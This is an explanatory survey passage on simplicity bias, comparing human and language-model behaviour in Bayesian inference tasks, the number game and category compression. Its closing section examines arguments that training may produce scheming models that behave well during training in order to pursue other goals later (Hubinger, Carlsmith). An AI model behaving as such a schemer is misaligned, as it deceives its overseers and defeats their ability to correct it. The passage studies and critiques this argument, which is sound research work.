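A preference for simplicity can arise even when the learner initially considers simple and complex hypotheses equally likely. Suppose one hypothesis allows 10 possible results and gives each a probability of 1/10, while a more flexible one allows 100 and gives each a probability of 1/100. If a result that both allow occurs, the first hypothesis becomes ten times as probable as the second. This happens because the flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over more results, and the comparison doesn't require measuring the length of either hypothesis.

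Narain, Smeets and colleagues (2014), in *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle*, used this kind of calculation to study how people learn the relation between two quantities. Participants had to shoot at a target that appeared briefly on a screen. A formula they hadn't been told linked the target's position to the time it appeared. In the main experiment, with 31 participants, the formula was a constant, a straight line or a quadratic curve, and it changed twice without warning. Narain and colleagues estimated which formula each person was using from the timing of their shots. The most probable formula was usually the simplest one that fitted, and people learned simpler formulas faster.

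Their method gave the three kinds of formula equal probability at the start but automatically penalised flexible ones, for the reason just described. Part of the apparent preference for simplicity could therefore come from the analysis. To check, Narain and colleagues ran the same analysis on a simulated participant who knew the formulas. The faster learning of simple formulas could also have another explanation. A straight line has fewer numbers to estimate than a quadratic curve, so any efficient learner would need fewer shots to estimate them.

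The case for a single principle would be stronger if a description language that researchers had fixed for one task then worked for another. Planton and colleagues come closest to showing this. They took their language for tones from earlier work on how people remember a series of positions around an octagon, and reduced it to two positions. The reduced language also predicted performance when they replaced the tones with pictures.

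Nobody knows whether the same language would work for Shepard's categories, and there is a reason to doubt it. The language for tones has a basic instruction for switching between A and B, and people do find ABABABAB easy. "Or else" is a similar operation for categories, since it reverses the answer whenever any one feature changes. But if "or else" counts as simple, type VI should be far easier to learn than it is. If people use one mental language for both tasks, some operations must be much simpler for sequences than for categories.

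## People and networks given the same choice between a simple and a flexible explanation

A narrow hypothesis can beat a more flexible one even when the learner starts with no preference between them, as in the earlier example of 10 possible results against 100. The usual measure of this effect is the marginal likelihood, the probability a hypothesis gives the data, averaged over all settings of its adjustable parts:

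marginal likelihood = average of p(data | setting) over all settings

Maximum likelihood scores each hypothesis by its best-fitting setting, which favors flexible hypotheses because they are more likely to include a setting that fits. The marginal likelihood also counts the settings that fit badly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that the marginal likelihood balances a model's fit against the range of settings and predictions the model permits.

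### A point against a line

*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two possible sources of a dot on a flat surface. One source is at the point (0, 0). The other is somewhere on the line from (−½, 1) to (½, 1), with every position equally likely. Each source scatters dots around itself in a bell-shaped pattern with a standard deviation of 1. One dot appears at (0, ½).

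The dot is half a unit from both the point and the middle of the line, so the best fit under each hypothesis gives it the same probability density, 0.140. The rest of the line is further away, and a source at either end would give the dot a density of only 0.124. The average over the whole line is 0.135, or 0.96 times the figure for the point. If the two hypotheses were equally probable at the start, the point hypothesis now has a probability of 51%.

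The penalty is small because the line is short compared with the scatter of the dots. If the line ran from −5 to 5, its marginal likelihood would be only 0.25 times that of the point. More data also increase the penalty. If ten dots had an average position of (0, ½), the short line would have 0.70 times the marginal likelihood of the point, because ten dots are stronger evidence against a source near the line's ends. Encoding the dots would then take about half a bit more with the line than with the point. A better fit could still offset this penalty. The two marginal likelihoods would be equal if the average height of the ten dots rose from 0.5 to about 0.535, and the line's would be higher beyond that.

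When the number of observations, n, is large, each adjustable number adds a penalty of roughly ½ log2 n bits, the same as in minimum description length. The weights for the average can be arbitrary, however, because the meaning of "every position equally likely" depends on how one measures position. Piasini and colleagues use weights that do not depend on how one labels the positions.

### Ten dots and two shapes

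Piasini and colleagues ran this comparison as an experiment with 202 people recruited online. On each trial, participants saw two shapes and ten dots and decided which shape was more likely to contain the source of the dots. The instructions compared the source to a flower scattering seeds from one of two flower beds. The computer chose between the two shapes with equal probability.

There were four versions of the task, each completed by about 50 people and designed to test one kind of complexity:

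- Dimensionality is the number of adjustable numbers. A point has none, while a line has one, the position along it.
- The boundary penalty applies when the best setting is at the edge of what a hypothesis allows. If a line points its end at the dots, moving along it in the only possible direction leads away from them.
- Volume is the number of distinguishable settings. In this task, it depends on the length of the line.
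- Robustness depends on the curvature of the shape. A curve that bends around the dots has many points near them, so it loses less by averaging than one that bends away.

Piasini and colleagues measured how strongly each penalty affected a person's choices relative to the distance between the dots and the shapes. A sensitivity of 0 means the person used only distance, and 1 means they balanced distance and the penalty ideally. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment with different instructions.

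| Kind of complexity | Sensitivity when asked for the source | Sensitivity when asked for the nearest shape |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness | 2.21 | 2.27 |

On average, people were sensitive to all four kinds of complexity. They gave dimensionality more than four times its ideal weight, while the effect of volume was weak and rather uncertain (0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.12). People whose sensitivity was further from the ideal value of 1 tended to be less accurate, especially in the dimensionality and robustness versions. Preferring the simpler shape helped in this task, but many people preferred it too strongly.

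Participants probably did not learn their preference for simplicity during the experiment. An ideal observer would get only about five more answers right in 500 trials than someone who used distance alone, and participants saw their scores only after each block of 100 trials.

Piasini and colleagues suggest that people gave more weight to the features that are easier to work out. People can easily see that a line has one more dimension than a point, but measuring volume can mean adding up all of a hypothesis's settings. That explanation is doubtful for this task because, as they point out in their reply to the referees of *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, volume here depends only on the length of the line, so it may not be very hard to compute.

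### When simplicity was no use

In a second experiment, 201 new participants saw the same kinds of shapes and dots but had to say which shape was closest to the centre of the dots. The right answer depended only on distance, so a preference for the simpler shape could only cause mistakes. Participants still preferred simpler shapes. Their sensitivity to dimensionality was about half that in the first experiment, but the other three measures hardly changed.

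Piasini and colleagues also trained 50 neural networks on each version of the instructions. Each network received pictures of the two shapes and the coordinates of the dots, and output its choice. Networks trained to find the source were more accurate than people, and their sensitivities were closer to the ideal. Networks trained to find the nearest shape had sensitivities close to zero for all four kinds of complexity.

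The networks' preference in this experiment therefore came from the task. The human preference did not depend on the instructions in the same way. Piasini and colleagues think that people asked for the nearest shape were unsure which part of each shape was closest, so they averaged over the possibilities without being told to. Carelessness would not explain the result, because in simulations random errors in choosing did not move the boundary between the two answers, and errors in seeing the dots moved it in favour of the more complex shape.

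The networks trained with the correct answers, while people had only a short practice session, so the comparison was not entirely equal. People may also need more practice to abandon a habit that usually helps them. Their preference for simplicity persisted when the instructions changed, but the experiment did not test whether it would persist after thousands of corrected examples.

The journal *eLife* published the study by Piasini and colleagues as a reviewed preprint in 2025 and assessed its evidence as "convincing". One referee objected that the study used only four pairs of shapes. Piasini and colleagues replied that the boundary and robustness penalties took many values during the experiment because they also depend on where the dots fall, but agreed that a wider range of shapes would be useful.

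Piasini and colleagues used small networks designed for comparing two shapes, so their results don't show that neural networks in general lack a simplicity bias. The evidence for such a bias in ordinary training also concerns the complexity of the function a network learns, rather than the complexity of the shapes it chooses between. "Choose the nearest shape" may be a very simple function even though it doesn't favor the simpler shape. The experiment also didn't measure program length. A long line is more flexible than a short one, but takes hardly any more bits to describe.

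### Networks that learn to use the razor

Training can also teach a network to prefer attributing new data to a simpler source. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on sequences from randomly generated Markov chains. In half the chains, each symbol depended only on the one before it, and in the rest, on the previous three. A three-symbol chain can reproduce any one-symbol chain by ignoring the two earlier symbols, so the three-symbol kind can always fit a sequence at least as well.

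When a new sequence came from a simple chain, the trained network based its predictions on pairs of symbols, in line with the simple hypothesis. When the sequence came from a complex chain, it used groups of four. The network inferred the kind of chain by in-context learning.

Deora and colleagues explain this with the marginal likelihood. With an alphabet of three symbols, for example, the simple chain has 6 adjustable probabilities and the complex one has 54. For a sequence of 300 symbols, each probability adds about 4.1 bits to the description, so the complex chain's extra 48 add nearly 200 bits. If the sequence really comes from a complex chain, the better fit saves bits on every symbol, and in a long enough sequence these savings exceed the added length. The two kinds of chain were equally common in training, so the network did not need a prior preference for the simple kind.

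A test with numerical formulas separates the two hypotheses even more clearly. Some formulas used 20 input numbers, and others used only the first 10 of them. With 10 to 19 examples, both kinds of formula can fit perfectly but usually predict different answers for a new case. When the examples came from a 10-number formula, the network's predictions were much closer to those of the 10-number formula than to those of the 20-number one.

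The preference depended on the training data. Networks trained only on complex chains did not switch to pairs of symbols when they received a sequence from a simple chain. This agrees with Piasini and colleagues' result, although the networks and tasks were very different. Averaging can favour a simple hypothesis only if the learner treats that hypothesis as a separate possibility, and training on complex chains alone did not require these networks to do so.

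Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which they had not trained. They gave it strings of 5 to 7 binary digits, each with a label that matched both the first digit and the majority of three chosen digits. They then asked it to label a string for which these two rules disagreed. GPT-4 usually followed the first digit, but when only the majority rule fitted the examples, its answers agreed more with that rule.

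This looks like the same preference, but averaging may not be the main reason for it. Both rules predict every label with certainty, so neither loses probability by allowing more labels. Strings of five digits allow 10 majority rules that use three digits and 5 rules that copy one digit, so if one rule of each kind fits, the majority rule is penalized only by a factor of two. GPT-4's choice may instead reflect how familiar or noticeable the first digit is. The test used only 50 prompts in each condition and one pair of rules.

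### The number game

In the number game, a task Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999, people choose between narrow and broad rules. A computer program produces some whole numbers up to 100, and participants judge which others it might produce. After seeing 2, 16 and 4, people expect 8 or 32 more than 12. They favour "powers of 2" over "even numbers", although both rules fit the examples.

There are 7 powers of 2 in the range (counting 1) and 50 even numbers. If the program picks numbers at random from those that obey its rule, each example is about 7 times as probable under the narrow rule. Three examples make it about 360 times as probable, by the formula

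p(examples | rule) = 1 / (size of the rule's set)^n

where n is the number of examples. This is called the size principle. It penalises broad rules for the same reason as the marginal likelihood penalises the line.

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of five language models in the game, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, with those of 606 people. It also includes a version with cities, in which Austin, Dallas and Houston should suggest Texas rather than the whole United States. When asked directly, the models showed no strong tendency to move towards the narrowest rule as the number of examples grew.

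When the prompt listed each number's properties, such as that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2, GPT-4o's answers came very close to people's. Gaps in knowledge of numbers and cities did not explain the models' earlier failures. It seems that GPT-4o could favour a narrow rule when given the candidates, but did not reliably consider them on its own.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used the same human data to test OpenAI's o1-mini. They compared both the model's and people's answers with several versions of a Bayesian model. The table shows how far each version was from the answers, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible difference).

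| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over rules, with the best-fitting balance between kinds of rule | **0.30** | 0.49 |
| Averages over rules but ignores their size | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable rule | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Uses only the rule that fits the examples best | 0.66 | **0.42** |

People's answers resembled an average over many rules, while o1-mini's were closest to maximum likelihood. The difference was clearest after a single example. Given only the number 15, people also accepted nearby numbers and multiples of 5, but o1-mini mostly accepted only 15. Maximum likelihood gives the same result, because a rule that allows only 15 makes the example certain. A strong preference for narrow rules can therefore prevent a learner from generalising at all, unless it starts with some reason to consider broader rules plausible.

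As the second row shows, a model that ignored the size of the rules described people nearly as well as the best one, so these results are better evidence that people average over rules than that they penalise broad ones. The best match for o1-mini was also fairly poor. The AI models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available.

### Other explanation tasks

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, asked language models to explain facts about imaginary creatures. If several rats and squirrels turn out to be mammals, for example, a model could propose that all rats are mammals and that all squirrels are. But if it knows that both are rodents, the single hypothesis "all rodents are mammals" is enough. The quality score rewards hypotheses that explain many observations each:

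quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis / average uses per correct hypothesis

In one example, three correct hypotheses are each used three times. A set of five hypotheses that explains the same facts is used 10 times in total, an average of 2 per hypothesis, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67.

The models usually did well when only one fact was missing and the hierarchy of creatures was shallow. With several missing facts and deeper hierarchies, they often explained all the observations without finding the simplest set. Some answers repeated an observation as its own explanation. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4 did better than Llama 3 70B, but they too found a valid explanation more often than the simplest one.

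Sun and Saparov treat "All rodents are mammals" as the simpler answer because it is broader, whereas the number game favours the narrower rule, so a model could do well on one task and badly on the other without being inconsistent. They also compared the answers with a correct solution, so a model could score lower because of poor reasoning even if it tended to give simple explanations.

Researchers have also tested language models on causal reasoning. In one type of test, a machine lights up when certain objects are placed on it, and participants have to work out which ones. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that agents based on language models reliably discovered "or" rules, under which any one of the right objects is enough, but failed on "and" rules, which require a combination. Adults have often shown the same bias toward "or" rules, while young children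 have not.

"And" and "or" rules are equally long in Feldman's measure, so this shared bias isn't a preference for shorter rules. In adults, the bias depends on how they receive the evidence. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) attributes adults' earlier failures to watching demonstrations instead of choosing their own tests. Language models did not consistently benefit from choosing tests, and they did worse than the best human explorers on "and" rules.

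The closest test to Lombrozo's choice between one disease and two examines how people judge a second possible cause when they already know of one. If the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain a less likely explanation. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared the causal judgments of people and more than 20 language models on the same problems. Most of the models lowered the probability of the second cause sharply, while people lowered it only a little. Probability theory requires such a reduction when independent causes can each produce the effect, so the models' sharper reduction does not by itself show a stronger preference for a single cause.

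*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that language models fitted people's behaviour in four experiments at least as well as Bayesian models that search through rules in a mental language. The match could mean that people and language models favour the same rules, but the language models might also have learned from human writing which rules people tend to choose.

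## Human categories and language-model categories measured as compression

The word "bird" covers robins, penguins and thousands of other species, so it does not tell a listener which one the speaker had in mind. A vocabulary is therefore a kind of lossy code. Two papers at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, compare the efficiency of such codes in people and language models and seem to reach opposite conclusions. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, conclude that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, build on evidence that human colour words are close to the theoretical optimum, and find that many language models fall short of the human standard.

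Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, who reported the two phases of training in a 2017 paper with Tishby, co-wrote the first of the two papers, and Noga Zaslavsky, Tishby's co-author in 2015, co-wrote the second. Both papers adapt the information bottleneck but measure loss differently, which accounts for most of their disagreement. A review by Xie and Alanwar (2026), *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, puts both conclusions in one paragraph without mentioning it.

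### Colour words as a code

The work on colour goes back to Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*. In their model, a speaker has one of 330 standard colour chips in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour. The speaker's idea of the colour is slightly blurred. The model represents it as a bell-shaped distribution around the right chip in CIELAB, a system of coordinates in which colours that look alike to people lie close together. By the information bottleneck's formula, an efficient vocabulary has a low value of

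I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

where M is the speaker's blurred idea, W is the word and U is the colour. Here I(M;W) is called the vocabulary's complexity and I(W;U) its accuracy.

A language with a single colour word has a complexity of 0 bits and an accuracy of 0. If people needed to talk about all 330 chips equally often, a language with a separate word for each would have a complexity of log2 330, or about 8.4 bits. Its accuracy would be lower than that, because many of the words would mark differences that speakers can hardly see. Between these extremes, each value of β has its own best vocabulary, and these vocabularies form a curve that shows the highest possible accuracy at each level of complexity.

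Zaslavsky and colleagues compared this curve with English and with the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies named the chips. The languages lay close to the curve, and small changes in β accounted for much of the variation between them. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* reproduced the result with a new version of the model and noted that the languages cluster towards the simple end of the curve. Researchers have since applied the method to personal pronouns, words such as "this" and "that", and markers of tense, according to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026).

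A vocabulary can be near the curve without being useful. For example, a language with only one colour word is exactly on it. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, make the same point about words for relatives, where a very simple system can count as optimal and still be too ambiguous to be useful. Judging a vocabulary therefore requires looking at its complexity as well as its distance from the curve.

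In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one had to communicate a colour to the other. The networks developed efficient vocabularies, with much the same range of complexity and accuracy as human languages, but only when they had to use discrete symbols, like words, rather than continuous signals. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming is a general property of communication with discrete symbols.

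### Language models name the chips

Imel and Zaslavsky tested 39 language models, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.0. Each prompt gave one colour chip's red, green and blue values as numbers between 0 and 1 and asked the model to choose one of 14 English colour words, such as "Red", "Peach" or "Maroon". A model's answers for all 330 chips made up its colour vocabulary.

Many base models and some small models trained to follow instructions produced no coherent categories. The models' colour vocabularies were often less complex than that of English speakers. Larger models with instruction training usually did better, and Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came close to English. Llama 3.3 70B did not, although it has more than twice as many weights as Gemma. Olmo 2 32B grouped the colours more like Mayoruna, an Amazonian language in the survey, than like English.

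The results also depended on how the prompt presented the colours. Showing the chip as a picture helped smaller models but not larger ones, which sometimes did worse. When Imel and Zaslavsky gave the four best models CIELAB coordinates instead of red, green and blue (RGB) values, all four did much worse, even though CIELAB matches human perception better. This is probably because web pages contain many colours written as RGB values. A model that names colours well in this test may simply have learned how people use English colour words.

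### Passing a vocabulary down a chain

To look for a preference that goes beyond the English in the training data, Imel and Zaslavsky used iterated learning, in which each learner's answers become the next learner's lessons. They copied a 2013 experiment by Xu, Dowman and Griffiths in which participants learned made-up words for a sample of the chips and then labelled all 330. The next participant learned from a sample of those labels, and so on for 13 generations. The first participant in each of the 20 chains learned random pairings of words and colours, but over the generations the labels became more regular and came to resemble those of real languages.

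This happens because each learner sees only a few examples and has to guess the rest, so even a slight preference for one kind of guess can build up along the chain. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that if all the learners follow Bayes' rule and start from the same prior, a long enough chain produces each possible vocabulary with the probability the prior assigns to it. The result then depends on the learners' inductive bias and not on the random starting point. Real learners may not meet these conditions, and 13 generations may not be long enough, so the proof is only a guide to interpreting the chains.

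In the version for language models, the prompt lists sets of three numbers, called "features", with labels such as "Tovo" and "Feglu", and doesn't mention colour. There are six times as many examples as words, so a chain with six words starts from 36 examples and leaves nearly 300 chips for the model to label. Imel and Zaslavsky then draw a new set of examples at random from the model's answers and put them in a new prompt. The weights never change, so each "generation" is the same model with different examples in its prompt.

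In chains run with Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, all four models moved from random vocabularies towards the optimal curve, mostly within about four generations. Only Gemini ended up with vocabularies across the range of complexity found in human languages, while the others settled at the simple end. Gemini's vocabularies were also more efficient, on average, than those of the human chains.

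Any learner that gives similar colours the same label will form compact categories, which might be enough to produce an efficient vocabulary. Imel and Zaslavsky tested this in two ways. First, they shifted each final vocabulary along the range of hues, so that every category kept its shape but covered different colours. This made Gemini's vocabularies significantly less efficient, but the results for the other models were less clear. Second, they replaced the language model with a program that gave each chip the label of the most similar example. In chains with 14 words, Gemini's vocabularies were more efficient and more like human languages than the program's, but the other three models' vocabularies were less like human languages than the program's.

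The other models may have been limited by poor recall of the prompt rather than by their preferences. With 14 words, the prompt contains 84 examples. When Imel and Zaslavsky asked the models to repeat the labels in the prompt, only Gemini ever got 80% of them right, and it did so only sometimes. They also ran 20 chains with four smaller models, and 19 ended with one word for all colours. A one-word vocabulary is on the curve, so those 19 chains reached it without distinguishing any colours.

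In these chains, nobody has to use the words to communicate, so little stops a vocabulary from shrinking. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) had neural networks both learn from earlier networks and communicate with each other, and the networks reached efficient vocabularies. Imel and Zaslavsky propose adding communication as a next step for language models.

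They conclude that Gemini has a bias towards efficient compression and is not just repeating patterns from its training data. The made-up words rule out the simplest kind of repetition, but Gemini could have recognised the numbers as colours and reused boundaries it had learned from human languages. That would also explain why shifting the categories made them worse.

Imel and Zaslavsky's attempt to extend the result gives some support to this suspicion. They tried a similar task with circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini did poorly when the prompt described each circle by two numbers, and they suggest this is because no text online links such numbers to anything visible. When they used pictures instead, Gemini developed compact categories based on both size and angle. They did not measure how efficient those categories were, and they say the origin of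 the bias is still unclear.

### Everyday categories in embeddings

Shani and colleagues used 1,049 everyday items from three psychology studies of the 1970s, grouped into 34 categories, including furniture, fruit and birds. Participants in those studies had rated how good an example of its category each item was. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

For each of more than 40 language models, the researchers collected the embeddings of the items and grouped them with k-means. This procedure starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats the last two steps. The goal is to minimise the total squared distance between the items and their centres.

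Shani and colleagues compared these groups with the psychologists' categories on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average was about 0.55, which is a little high because they used each model's layer that agreed best with the human categories. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size. The paper's text gives an average of about 0.45 for embeddings taken from before the first layer, but no model in its detailed table scores above 0.29. The later layers' figures may still be right, but the discrepancy needs an explanation.

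The embeddings were much less informative about typicality. If they reflected human judgments, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. Word2Vec, a much simpler system from 2013 that gives each word one fixed embedding, reached 0.35 to 0.44. These correlations only concern distances between embeddings, so a chatbot with a low correlation might still answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical.

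To compare efficiency, Shani and colleagues gave each way of grouping the items a total cost:

cost = I(X;C) + β × spread

Here X is the item and C is its group, so the first term is the number of bits of information that knowing the group gives about the item. The spread is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. With β set to 1, the sum of the two terms was lower for the groups found by k-means than for the human categories, for every number of groups they tried. They interpret this as a difference in aims, in which language models favour compact statistics and people keep "inefficient" categories because these are more useful for flexible reasoning.

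They also report that the cost did not predict scores on MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, which they take as further evidence that efficiency is not the same as ability. Of the 13 models they compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest cost and Gemma 2 9B the highest, yet Gemma scored slightly better on MMLU (0.72 against 0.68). The correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.68 to 0.39, so the test can't rule out a relationship. The result also doesn't contradict the strong link that Huang and colleagues found between benchmark scores and bits per character, because their measure counts the bits needed to encode text, whereas this cost measures how tightly a list of nouns falls into groups.

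### Two groupings that cost one bit

Neither paper discusses the other's result, but a small example shows how their formulas differ. Take four items at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. Grouping them as {0, 1} and {10, 11} or as {0, 10} and {1, 11} takes 1 bit either way, because the name of a group narrows four possibilities to two. Every item is 0.5 from the centre of its group in the first grouping and 5 in the second, so the spreads are 0.25 and 25. With β at 1, the bits and the spread add up to 1.25 for the first grouping and 26 for the second, so the first is much better.

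Now suppose that all that matters is whether a number is odd or even. If even numbers count as 0 and odd numbers as 1, the spread of the first grouping is still 0.25, but the spread of the second is 0. The second grouping is now better, although the items and the number of bits haven't changed.

The bottleneck formula for colours contains no distances, but the speaker's uncertainty about which nearby item they mean has the same effect. If a speaker who means 0 or 1 can't tell which of the two it is, and likewise for 10 and 11, the words of the first grouping give the listener 1 bit about the item. The words of the second give none, because either word leaves all four items equally likely. Without this uncertainty, both groupings give 1 bit, so the formula doesn't favour either.

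| | {0, 1} and {10, 11} | {0, 10} and {1, 11} |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in bits | 1 | 1 |
| Spread, by position | **0.25** | 25 |
| Spread, by odd or even | 0.25 | **0** |
| Accuracy in bits, if speakers confuse neighbours | **1** | 0 |
| Accuracy in bits, with no confusion | 1 | 1 |

The choice of distance, or of the pattern of confusion, therefore determines which categories score better. Shani and colleagues measured distance in the embeddings of the model they were testing, and formed the model's groups with k-means, which searches for the smallest spread in those same embeddings. The human categories came from psychologists' lists, which were made independently of the embeddings. For the same number of groups, the human categories could have a smaller spread only if k-means had missed a better solution.

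The human categories were unlikely to make up the difference in bits. The smallest dataset has 48 items in 8 categories. If each category has 6 items, the human grouping takes 3 bits, the most that any division into 8 groups can need. In that case, 8 k-means groups would do at least as well in total unless the search went badly. The formula doesn't guarantee k-means a lower total for other numbers of groups, but the comparison still uses a space that only the k-means groups were built to fit.

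The lists put the human categories at a further disadvantage because they include poor examples, such as a bat among the birds and a Band-Aid among the clothing. These examples let the psychologists study how typicality varies. Including the bat increases the spread of "bird", but few people would group a bat with robins if they were sorting the items themselves.

The cost adds bits to squared distances, so it also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If the four items were at 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1, the grouping {0, 0.1} and {1, 1.1} would have a total cost of 1.0025. Putting all four in one group would now have a lower cost, 0.2525. A comparison between models, like the one with MMLU scores, is meaningful only if their embeddings are on a common scale.

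Shani and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They explain that they used spread because they had no outside target for the categories to predict, and they describe their measures as "one lens among many". But their claim that people are less efficient goes further than the measure supports. The findings on agreement and typicality do not depend on the total cost, so they still show that embeddings contain much of the information needed to recover everyday categories, and that closeness to the category's name is a poor guide to typicality in most of the models.

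Imel and Zaslavsky's standard favours people because it measures loss by human colour vision. This is appropriate for testing whether a model's colour words would suit human speakers and listeners, but less so for testing how well the model compresses the numbers in its prompt. Sorting the 330 chips by k-means on their red, green and blue values would almost certainly give categories with a smaller spread in those values than the same number of English colour words would, even though English could still be near the optimum for human vision.

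| | Shani and colleagues | Imel and Zaslavsky |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Everyday things, such as birds and furniture | 330 colour chips |
| Source of the model's categories | k-means on the model's embeddings | The model's answers to prompts |
| Measure of loss | Spread in the model's embeddings | Information lost about colours, given human vision |
| Result for people | Higher cost than the k-means groups | Close to the optimum |
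| Result for models | Lower cost than the human categories | Mixed; Gemini 2.0 matches the human range in the chains |

A direct test would score human and model categories for the same everyday things by the same outside standard. CIELAB provides such a standard for colours, but there is no equivalent for furniture or birds. Le and colleagues object that when researchers have applied the bottleneck to discrete things such as pronouns, their assumptions about which meanings people confuse have often been ad hoc. For kinship terms, Le and colleagues assumed no confusion, because speakers know which relative they mean. In their version of the formula, any set of kinship words is optimal as long as the listener interprets it ideally, including a set that uses one word for both grandmothers and nephews.

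## Whether a goal that is simple to state is simple for a network

Whether people or language models had the more efficient categories depended on how researchers measured loss. Some arguments about AI risk have a similar weakness. They predict which goals training will produce based on which goals are simple, so their conclusions depend on how simplicity is measured. The best known concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue other goals later. In a talk transcribed as *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that training will produce schemers by default.

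### Three kinds of well-behaved model

A schemer and a model with the intended goal both behave well on the training examples, so which one training produces depends on the network's inductive bias. Hubinger illustrates the general problem with a game-playing agent that was supposed to fetch a gold coin. The coin was always at the right edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead. Developers can correct that mistake by moving the coin. Hubinger assumes that they have corrected all such mistakes, so every remaining candidate model understands exactly what the developers want and does it during training.

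Hubinger compares the candidates to Christians who all follow the Bible. A model like Christ has the developers' goal built in. A model like Martin Luther has a built-in aim to find out what they want and do it, as Luther studied the Bible. A model like Blaise Pascal obeys only because it expects obedience to serve some other long-term goal. Hubinger argues that there is essentially one Christ, several Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals, because almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to obey for now.

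A second version of the argument compares lengths. It treats a model as having three parts:

description length = world model + search procedure + goal

The world model holds the network's knowledge, and the search procedure uses it to choose actions. All the candidates need much the same knowledge and planning ability, so only the length of the goal differs. A Christ has to contain a full description of what the developers want. A Pascal can have the simplest possible long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out what the developers want while it is running. The Pascal's advantage grows as the developers' wishes get more complicated.

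Working this out takes extra computation, which counts against the schemer. Hubinger doubts that this disadvantage is enough to prevent scheming, because larger networks, which can do more computation, tend to generalise better. He doesn't know how large the schemer's overall advantage is, and says it could be 10 bits or 10,000. He also gives an argument that doesn't depend on simplicity, about the steps by which training might turn an early goal into a long-term one.

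### A million to one, or a thousand to one against

Under a program-length prior like Solomonoff's, each extra bit halves a goal's probability. If a schemer's goal is 20 bits shorter than the developers' goal, the prior favours it by 2^20, or about a million to one. But if switching to another programming language adds 30 bits to the schemer's goal and none to the developers', the odds become about a thousand to one against the schemer's goal.

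| Language | Schemer's goal | Developers' goal | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 bits | 220 bits | 1,048,576 to 1 for the schemer |
| B | 230 bits | 220 bits | 1,024 to 1 against |

The invariance theorem permits this, since its constant can easily exceed 30 bits. Anyone who uses the argument therefore needs a reason to think that their language matches the bias of real networks. "Simple" could mean at least four things here:

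- Short in English. "Get gold coins" is three words.
- Short as a program. A program would have to define gold, coins and getting. "Minimise the average log loss on the next token" sounds more complicated, but takes only a few lines of code.
- Cheap in weights. This is how much of its capacity a network would have to devote to the goal, given what it already stores.
- Easily reached by training. A goal could be cheap to store but unlikely to develop from the network's current weights.

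A goal often seems simple because it is short in English. Hubinger's comparison of lengths requires the goal to be short when written as a program. A prediction about real networks requires that a network can represent it with few weights or that training can reach it easily.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, distinguishes program length from the number of weights a network uses. He usually prefers to count weights, because the count doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. He also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable. "The murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but calling it simpler for that reason and then inferring that it is more probable would be circular.

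Carlsmith thinks the best reason to expect a preference for simple goals is that they leave more weights free for improving performance. Another possible reason is that a simplicity bias helps networks learn because patterns in the real world tend to be simple. He points out that this explanation doesn't extend readily to goals, because a network can be right or wrong about where a planet will be next month, but there is no true goal for it to discover.

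### The price of a concept the network already has

Carlsmith estimates how many weights a schemer could free up by having a simple goal. If a network has a trillion weights and uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as "honesty", each concept takes up at most a million weights on average. Leaving one out would free up about a millionth of the network's weights.

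Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to appear honest in training. The relevant measure is how many extra weights it takes to use a concept as a goal once the network has learned it. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but he sees no obvious reason why pursuing it should take more weights than pursuing pleasure once a person knows both.

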